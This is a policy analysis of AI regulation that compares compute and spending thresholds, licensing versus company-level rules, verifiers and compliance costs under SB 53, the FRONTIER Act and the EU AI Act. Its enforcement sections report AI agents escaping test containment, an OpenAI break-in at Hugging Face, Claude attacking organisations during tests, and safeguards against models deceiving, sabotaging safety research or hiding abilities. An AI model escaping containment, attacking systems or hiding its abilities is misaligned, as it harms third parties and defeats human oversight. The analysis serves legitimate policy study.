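| Giant | Escapes | Covered | Escapes | Covered |
| Start-up | Lower tier only | Covered once it offers the model in the EU | Lowest tier only | Covered |
| Foreign lab | Escapes | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Escapes | Escapes |
| Biology company | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

The giant's spending over 36 months is six times what the FRONTIER Act's top tier requires, but it isn't a frontier developer because it has no model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it would go from having no duties to having all of them. It could avoid that by stopping each run at 9.9 × 10^25. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, the giant's present models could match models that would have taken 3.6 ×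 10^26 operations a year earlier, so staying under the threshold might not limit its models' capabilities much.

The start-up has the largest model of the four but some of the lightest duties. The FRONTIER Act would require its report on the model to include any risk assessment it made under its safety framework. But developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so the start-up could publish only the release date and the supported languages. If it never released the model, it wouldn't have to publish a report.

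The $1 billion trigger covers the start-up only because it spent so much in the last year. If the start-up had spread the $2 billion evenly over the three years, the trigger would not have covered it.

The foreign lab falls outside the American laws because its model is too small, not because it is foreign. The EU's lower threshold does cover it, at least in principle, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let the lab avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU when it publishes the weights. A company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties. The rule is sensible for commercial products, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads the weights.

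Most of these laws wouldn't cover the biology company even if its model were much bigger. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only reads and writes DNA probably doesn't qualify at any size. The EU's rules have the same limit, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as having systemic risk. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The company is also too small to meet the spending trigger.

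The EU's law covers three of the four developers, but its threshold, which is ten times lower, also covers many models that are now far behind the frontier. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, when Grok 3 was the only one known to have passed 10^26.

### "And" and "or"

Much of the difference between these laws comes from how they join their tests. Here is the FRONTIER Act's test for a large developer:

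(a model above 10^26 operations) and (over $50 million in revenue) and (at least $1 billion in AI spending)

A developer has to pass every test joined by "and", so each extra test can only remove developers from the list. With "or", passing one test is enough, so each extra test can only add developers. The next table applies the same three tests to the four developers in different combinations.

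| How the law joins the tests | Who must have a safety framework |
|---|---|
| Model and revenue and spending | Nobody |
| Model and (revenue or spending) | The start-up |
| Model or spending | The giant and the start-up |
| Model or revenue or spending | The giant, the start-up and tens of thousands of ordinary businesses |

A law that covers only developers who meet every test can miss both the richest developer and the one with the largest model, because failing a single test exempts them. SB 53's upper tier has the same problem, since it requires developers to meet both a model test and a revenue test.

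King noticed part of this problem in the top tier, where a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still not count as very large. He proposes that meeting either the revenue test or the spending test should be enough. If Congress did the same in the middle tier, the start-up would need a framework and a yearly audit. The giant would still not be covered, because King would still require every covered company to meet the model test.

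The last row shows why legislators can't replace every "and" with "or". A busy supermarket can take in $50 million over three years, and nobody wants it to have to write a plan for catastrophic AI risk. Revenue is useful only for narrowing another test. Spending can be a test by itself, but only if the law defines it narrowly. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on any kind of AI, which stops developers from reclassifying their engineers. But under "model or spending", that definition would also cover a carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving cars. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would exclude the carmaker because it counts only work on advanced general-purpose models.

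Legislators have had good reasons to join tests with "and". Wiener added a cost test to SB 1047 to reassure start-ups, and a revenue test can reassure a university that trains a large model on donated computers. But these reasons are much stronger for expensive duties than for cheap ones. A yearly audit could be a serious burden for a small developer, while an incident report costs little and is most useful when it comes from a company that officials weren't watching. A law could therefore use "or" to decide who has to report incidents and "and" to decide who needs an audit. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since its lowest tier has only the model test. Adding "or $1 billion a year in spending on advanced general-purpose AI" to that tier would also cover the giant.

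It would still miss the foreign lab and the biology company, which fail all three tests. King also suggests letting a model qualify through a high score on any one of several official evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This might cover the foreign lab, if its model scored high enough on hacking, for example. But his wording still requires a foundation model, so it would not cover the biology company. To cover it, Congress would need a separate trigger for biological models, like the one in President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

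## Which approach is easier to enforce?

To enforce these laws, officials have to notice breaches and prove them. Under licensing, the basic offence is easy to spot, because a company that has released a model either has a licence for it or doesn't. Officials do the hard part earlier, when they decide whether the model is safe enough to license. Rules about a company's conduct are harder to police, because most breaches happen on internal servers or in meetings, and they can happen at any time.

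| | Rules about a model | Rules about a company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must observe | The model's behaviour in a test, and any release | Decisions, records and systems inside the company |
| What they must prove | That the model fails a standard, or that the company released it without permission | That the company broke a procedure or a promise |
| Whom they need | Specialists who can build and run tests for each danger | Examiners, security engineers and investigators |
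| What makes the work grow | More models and updates | More companies |

Suppose six developers each produce ten models a year and the law covers five kinds of danger. To regulate capabilities, officials would need 300 test results, before counting updates to old models. To regulate practices, six teams of examiners could cover the same companies however many models they built. The difference is smaller when tests can be automated. Britain's AI Security Institute took a long time to build the simulated network it used to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but each attack on the network then took few resources to run.

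Examiners can't watch everything, so they have to sample. If a developer runs 1,000 tests of its agents in a year and skips a required containment check in 20 of them, an examiner who pulls 50 records at random has nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one lapse. With 150 records, the chance is about 96%. These figures assume that the developer kept a record of every test. Even then, the examiner finds a lapse only after it happens, which is too late if an agent has already escaped.

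*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI's blueprint for a federal law, would use both model tests and company examinations because each can catch failures the other misses. Tests can show that a developer crossed a danger threshold and did nothing about it, and examinations can show that a developer never ran the test.

Licensing makes it easier to collect evidence because a company has to hand over its documents before it can get a licence. A company under investigation, by contrast, has an incentive to disclose as little as it can. An entity-based law could give companies the same incentive to disclose by making their licence to operate depend on cooperation with examiners.

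### The first cases

Officials and campaigners tried to hold AI developers to account in several disputes in 2026. The four below all concern developers' practices, although two also depend on a fact about a model.

| Dispute | What the claim concerns | What the developer could face |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53 | A practice: not following a safety framework. It may depend on what the model could do | Up to $1 million per violation |
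| California's suit against OpenAI | Practices: testing, monitoring and public statements | Court orders, loss of profits, $2,500 per violation |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Practices: safeguards, marketing and privacy | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Planned European Commission investigations | Practices: containment and risk assessment. They may depend on whether the model was on the market | Up to 3% of yearly sales |

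SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The first dispute began about a month after the law took effect. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required at that risk level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

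OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't.

If OpenAI's reading is right, California would have to show how long the model could work alone. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for that and relies on proxies. A simple claim that OpenAI broke a promise would then become a dispute about the model's capabilities, which are hard to measure. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the state would only have to show that the safeguards were missing. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

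California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, missing or ignoring warnings, and misleading the public about its safeguards. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. To prove deception, the state can compare what OpenAI promised with what its staff did, without having to measure what any model can do.

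The hard part is getting the records. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the complaint says, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

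These are one side's allegations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes an OpenAI spokesman who said the company had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. If every lab has the problem, that is a good argument for a rule that covers them all, but it does little to justify how OpenAI ran its tests.

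SB 53 might not have brought the other incidents to light. Companies generally have to report a loss of control if it leads to injuries or damage (Fortune, 2026). An agent's escape could therefore go unreported if it caused no harm, even though such escapes are the warnings an enforcer would most want.

California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. California is also seeking court orders, which could matter more than the money because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its tests.

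The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is also looking at conduct. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

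The marketing documents could be the most useful, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use is deceiving its customers. Without deception, the FTC would have to prove that a practice was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The break-in is an awkward case for that test because its main victim was another company. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over a 2012 order.

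### Does the EU's research exemption cover testing?

The European Commission has powers over AI developers, but it may not be able to use them against the summer's escapes by AI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked developers about security, including whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. The office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. Anthropic is involved because its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

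The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A Commission official said that the AI Office would not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that using a model inside a company might itself count as placing it on the market.

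The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, run to gather data. An accidental escape is hard to fit into that definition, even though Hugging Face's servers are real. Scannell's reading seems better for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the attack and which OpenAI released the same week.

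Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. This seems to conflict with Scannell's claim, also made to MLex, that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market.

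Bringing a formal case takes time. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, California sued four months later, and by early December the Commission had not opened a formal case. By contrast, the June letter that shut down Fable 5 took effect in about 90 minutes. Powers to act against a single model have the advantage of speed in an emergency, although the letter was quick partly because officials didn't have to prove anything first.

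### When developers write their own rules

SB 53 is easier to enforce than a law with detailed standards because each developer writes the standard it must meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that legislators removed the attorney general's power to write rules from the final version. The law also does not require outside audits, which Lawfare lists among the requirements of the vetoed SB 1047.

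ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies, but agrees that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and companies.

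Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a company for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it first, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments over the past two years. It gives no examples, but the public record supplies some:

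- OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.
- Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to systems that handle model weights. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would leave less careful developers to set the pace.
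- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the transparency pledge it had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

ARI's claim is right about Anthropic and OpenAI. The Google example is weaker because publishing a report late is different from lowering a safeguard. Some changes also added commitments, such as the regular public risk reports in Anthropic's 2026 revision. ARI is also right that no outside standard prevented these retreats. The 2025 changes came before SB 53 took effect, and the law would have required Anthropic only to explain its 2026 change.

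As a remedy, ARI proposes that government set minimum standards for every framework and never let those standards fall below the level already in force. Regulators could relax a technical requirement if better safety methods allowed it, provided that the public's margin of safety didn't shrink. Someone would then have to measure that margin, which again requires assessing what models can do.

### Do plans reduce pollution?

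Other industries have tried laws that make companies plan without telling them what to achieve. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied laws in fourteen American states that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. Some states, including Massachusetts, didn't require factories to carry out their plans. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared how their reported releases changed in states with and without such laws. The laws made releases about 30% lower than they would otherwise have been, but the effect faded after about six years.

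That is encouraging for SB 53, since it suggests that compulsory planning can change behaviour even if the company writes the plan. One weakness is that the plants reported their own releases, and only if their use of a chemical reached a threshold. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that plants dropping below that threshold could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

The comparison with AI is even weaker on motives. A factory that wastes fewer chemicals saves money, so while writing a plan it may find changes it wants to make anyway. Running more safety tests usually takes a developer more time and compute. Bennear could also count pounds of chemicals at thousands of plants, but the United States has fewer than a dozen frontier developers, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that their plans worked.

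In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer draw on food safety, industrial accidents and pollution to explain when planning rules make sense. If government can measure the result it wants, it should set a target for it. If it can't, but companies are alike, it can require a particular technology. Planning rules suit cases where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one technology to work for them all.

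Under this framework, the appropriate type of rule depends on the danger. Officials can measure a model's hacking ability fairly well, so they could set a limit on it. A planning rule is more appropriate for the risk of losing control of a model, because officials can't yet measure that risk and any technique they required might be obsolete within a year. But Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning rests on companies knowing more than government about how to control their risks. A meat plant knows what temperature kills bacteria, and an inspector can check the thermometer. AI developers know more about their models than officials do, but they don't yet know how to control those models reliably.

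### Who checks the developer, and who pays?

Independent verification organisations, like those in the FRONTIER Act, are meant to check developers without relying on the developers' word. But it is hard to keep these organisations strict when the developers they check also choose and pay them.

ARI's blueprint would let private bodies check whether a developer follows its framework, but would always leave government to judge whether the framework is good enough. Since no healthy market in verification exists, government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, each developer would choose an accredited verifier for each kind of danger, and government would examine the company alongside it. In the last phase, government would replace most of its own examinations with a second verifier that it assigns.

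To prevent capture, developers would pay into a fund that the regulator would use to pay the verifiers. The blueprint also limits how much of its revenue a verifier can earn from one developer, rotates the examiners, and restricts people from moving between developers and the bodies that examine them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that tested several of these ideas at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to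 repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, though its design can't show how much each change contributed. The repeated measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney again, but a second verifier who disagrees about whether a safety framework is adequate may just have a different opinion. The Gujarat method should work better for checkable facts, such as whether a developer ran a test or logged an escape.

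Having two examiners assess the same firm can also expose leniency. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state supervisors did. ARI would investigate any marked difference between two examinations of the same developer. Both supervisors in the banking study were public bodies, so government examiners can be lenient too.

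Someone also has to inspect the verifiers. ARI's model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the figure is still worrying because auditors have detailed standards and a century of practice, and AI verifiers would start without either.

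### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows the risk of letting companies check their own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. The 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

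A 2020 investigation of the 737 MAX crashes by the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and management as well as the FAA's weak oversight. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked on certification for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. During development, Boeing also made the MCAS flight-control software about four times as powerful, letting it move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, without making sure that the FAA's key safety staff understood the change.

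Licensing failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which is easy to forget when people use aviation as a model for regulating AI. Each type of aircraft needed government approval, and the MAX had it. But regulators relied on information from Boeing and missed the importance of a late change to the software. AI developers change their models far more often than manufacturers change their aircraft.

The comparison with Boeing is less fair to independent verifiers, because Boeing's representatives worked for Boeing and reported to its managers, whereas a verifier would be a separate organisation with other clients. But the FAA had detailed standards to apply and decades of accident data, and regulators could ground every 737 MAX after the second crash, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

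### Supervising a whole company

Bank supervisors examine companies continuously, and ARI wants a similar team for each AI developer. *Entity-based vs Activity-based Regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, explains when finance needs rules for whole firms. An activity-based rule applies to everyone who does a certain thing, such as making a loan, while an entity-based rule applies to the combination of things that one firm does. A rule about loans alone would treat two firms that make identical loans the same way, even if one is more likely to collapse and take others with it because it funds its loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time.

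The paper offers a framework but does not measure which rules work better. Its reasoning supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that a developer's models can be more dangerous in combination than separately. But much of bank regulation works through capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses whatever their cause. AI developers have no equivalent protection against an escaped model. And bank regulators mainly fear that a large bank will fail, while a thriving AI developer may be more dangerous than a failing one.

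Supervisors inside a company may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's review found that its staff had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they saw. Similarly, OpenAI's staff noticed agents escaping weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An examiner needs the power to stop a test and superiors who will support that decision.

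Governments have few people to enforce either approach. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, about one per staff member. The office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

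The United States could have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of the rules for safety frameworks and verifiers, but it doesn't authorise any money for the office or give it special power to hire experts. A small office would do best to start with rules it can check against a record, such as a deadline for reporting every escape, and wait to judge whether a framework is good enough until it has staff who can.

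## What does each approach cost innovation, and who pays?

If developers need approval from an understaffed office, a finished model has to wait until somebody is free to examine it. Regulation also makes companies spend money on compliance and put off investments when they can't predict what officials will decide. Some start-ups never enter the market, and some businesses decide that using AI isn't worth the paperwork.

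| Approach | Main costs | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing models | Delay before each release, uncertainty about the decision | Developers, and customers waiting for the model |
| Rules for large developers | Compliance staff, audits, security | A handful of rich companies |
| Developer liability | Legal fees, insurance, cancelled releases | Developers, especially those that can't control how people use their models |
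| Use-based rules | Paperwork for each use, slower adoption | Businesses that use AI |

### What compliance costs

The best-known official cost estimate is for use-based rules. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, would cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025. That was up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verifying compliance could add another 2–5%. The underlying study, by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated the time each task would take and the cost of that staff time. For a system that cost €170,000 to build, the extra work came to at most about €29,000, or 17%.

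The Center for Data Innovation put the cost much higher that year, at €31 billion over five years and almost a fifth of AI investment. CEPS replied that its 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of AI applications, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. The two sides mostly disagreed about how many systems the law would cover and how much of the required work companies would do anyway.

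Neither estimate covers frontier developers, because legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. A hypothetical example can still show which developers would feel the cost of laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act most. Suppose a developer needs 15 people, at $400,000 each per year, to write a safety framework, report incidents and assess internal use. That would cost $6 million a year, which is 1.2% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold and less than 0.01% for one with revenue of $80 billion. The true cost could be several times higher, or much lower for a developer that already does most of this voluntarily.

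Costs also rise with the number of different laws a company has to follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could count training compute differently, for example by including or excluding compute from a training run that failed and had to restart. A model might then be a frontier model in one state but not in another. The SAFE AI Act draft would allow such differences. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" that lets states adopt stronger protections.

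### How many models, and how many companies?

A threshold that covers a few models today could cover many more in a few years. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and calls the burden on harmless ones a "compliance tax". Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 (both 90% intervals). A law that instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year, according to their median forecast.

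These forecasts assume that developers keep making their training runs bigger. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is a reason to expect lower numbers than forecast.

The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American frontier companies in 2025, and in 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology put the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Requiring a framework from each company is therefore likely to cost less than requiring a licence for each model, unless a framework costs much more than a licence review.

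### What a 45-day review costs

Suppose two developers improve their models at the same steady rate, and a year's improvements raise each company's yearly sales by $400 million. One releases a model every three months, and each release adds $100 million to its yearly sales. The other releases one model a year, which adds the whole $400 million. Now suppose a new law makes every model wait 45 days for review, and each review costs the developer $2 million in staff time.

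| | A release every three months | A release once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost per review | $100 million × 45/365 = $12.3 million | $400 million × 45/365 = $49.3 million |
| Reviews per year | 4 | 1 |
| Sales lost per year | $49.3 million | $49.3 million |
| Staff cost of reviews | $8 million | $2 million |
| Share of the year with a finished model in review | 49% | 12% |

Both companies lose the same amount of sales. The company that releases more often has four times as many delays, but each one holds back a quarter as much improvement. However, that company pays for more reviews.

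Competition can make the delay much more harmful to a company that releases models often. If a foreign rival that doesn't need approval matches each of the company's models three months after the model is ready, the review uses up half of the company's lead. A developer with a year's lead would lose only about an eighth of it.

The developer that releases often could save money by combining four small releases into one large one. That would be less safe, because people would have less chance to notice a problem while it was still small. A government can reduce the delay by starting its review before the model is finished, as the White House framework allows, so that some of the 45 days overlap with the developer's own testing.

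A deadline for government testing also limits how long a release can be delayed. Under the blueprint on OpenAI's website, the Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could release it anyway if the centre didn't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the requirement is therefore only as strong as the centre's capacity. The deadline spares developers from waiting on a slow agency, but it exposes the public to the risk of models released before testing is finished.

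### The price of uncertainty

Companies can plan for a predictable wait more easily than an unpredictable one. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to market waited 7.2 months longer for approval than the next company did, a difference of 34%. Stern roughly estimated the cost of a delay that long at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The technology's novelty explained little of the difference, but approvals became faster after the regulator published objective guidelines.

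This suggests that regulators can reduce delay by publishing their standards, without weakening them. That is a problem for the White House framework, which officials declined to publish, and for any licensing law that starts before regulators know what a model must pass. Frontier developers are always in the position of Stern's first company, since each new model can do things regulators haven't seen.

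Vague rules about a company's conduct also cause uncertainty, but the company can usually keep selling its products while it argues with the regulator. By contrast, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for 18 days.

### Incumbents and start-ups

Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be the first to enter a new device market, which fits the worry that licensing protects incumbents.

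A law can increase market concentration without requiring licences. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, governs how companies of all sizes handle personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied its effects on more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the short run, the websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. For AI too, an exemption for small companies may matter more to start-ups than whether the law regulates models or companies.

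Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough spending threshold spares start-ups and reduces the pressure towards concentration. But a company may try to stay below the threshold. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stop at 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated that the rules cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

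A threshold of $1 billion in yearly AI spending would probably have a weaker effect on growth. At the hypothetical cost of $6 million a year, compliance would add 0.6% to the expenses of a company at the threshold, and few companies would give up competing at the frontier to save that. If compliance were much more expensive, the company might sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department, which would add to the concentration the threshold was meant to prevent.

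Legislators can reduce the jump in compliance costs by phasing in duties as a company grows. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to hire licensed verification organisations, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act, a month later, kept that requirement only for its top tier, which saves companies in the middle tier money but weakens the outside check on them.

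Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to respond to compute thresholds by adjusting how they count compute so that their models stay just below the limit. They expect regulators to respond by auditing those developers' training methods. Both sides would spend money on this without making anyone safer.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't fix downloaded copies or monitor how people use them, which makes approval harder to get. An official who approves such a model has to be right the first time and has to consider what it could do after someone retrains it to remove its safeguards. The developer also earns nothing directly from free downloads, so it may have less money for a long review.

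Liability for what other people do with a model would be even harder on these developers. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the provider of an open-weight model can't control what someone else does with it. Even a model trained not to write fake reviews would struggle to tell a spammer from a customer who wanted help with a genuine review. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued more broadly in 2024 that if creators of general-purpose tools are liable for harmful uses, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create such tools (quoted in Willison, 2024).

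The same objection applies to the SAFE AI Act draft, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer couldn't shut down an agent that a stranger had built from its published weights, and might not know the agent existed until a victim made a legal claim. The sponsors should specify in the final text whether the rule covers such agents.

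Suppliers' liability can reduce innovation among their customers, as happened with medical implants. DuPont sold Teflon to a small company called Vitek, which used it to make jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of these cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo found that the suppliers' legal risk greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting. Congress gave the suppliers legal protection in 1998. If open-weight developers reacted to liability in the same way, the companies that build products on their models could lose more than the developers.

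Supporters of strict rules reply that release can't be reversed, so the decision to publish is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability away from everyone who might misuse it. This is a strong reason for the developer to be careful before publishing, but a weaker reason to make the developer pay for every later misuse, including misuse that no test would have predicted. A legislature could make developers liable for carelessness before release, such as publishing a model without testing its hacking ability. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training show that an open-weight developer can take some precautions before release.

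Rules for large developers burden open-weight developers the least. A small laboratory would be below the spending threshold, and a large one could report incidents, submit to audits and still release its weights.

Companies' opinions on open weights tend to match their business interests. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. According to Masnick of the blog Techdirt, OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out, which left Anthropic as the only major developer that hadn't. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic, which hasn't released any, competes with those models.

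### Are use-based rules the light option?

Many people in the industry think regulating use is the cheapest approach because it leaves developers alone. The investment firm a16z compares a model to a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but has no separate rules for making them. The firm adds that complex rules for building models would burden small developers without changing whether someone who commits fraud with AI is liable.

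Texas's HB 1709, as first proposed, shows how burdensome use-based rules can be. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its definition of a "decision" could have covered many small steps before the final choice about a job or a loan. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Using a chatbot to draft the job description might have triggered the same requirements.

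Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, although they also say the bill exempted small businesses that only use AI. The example still applies to a larger employer. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework.

The law that Texas passed instead, HB 149, mostly bans using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as deliberately encouraging self-harm, and doesn't require impact assessments from private companies. Both bills were use-based, so readers can't infer much about a bill's cost from that label.

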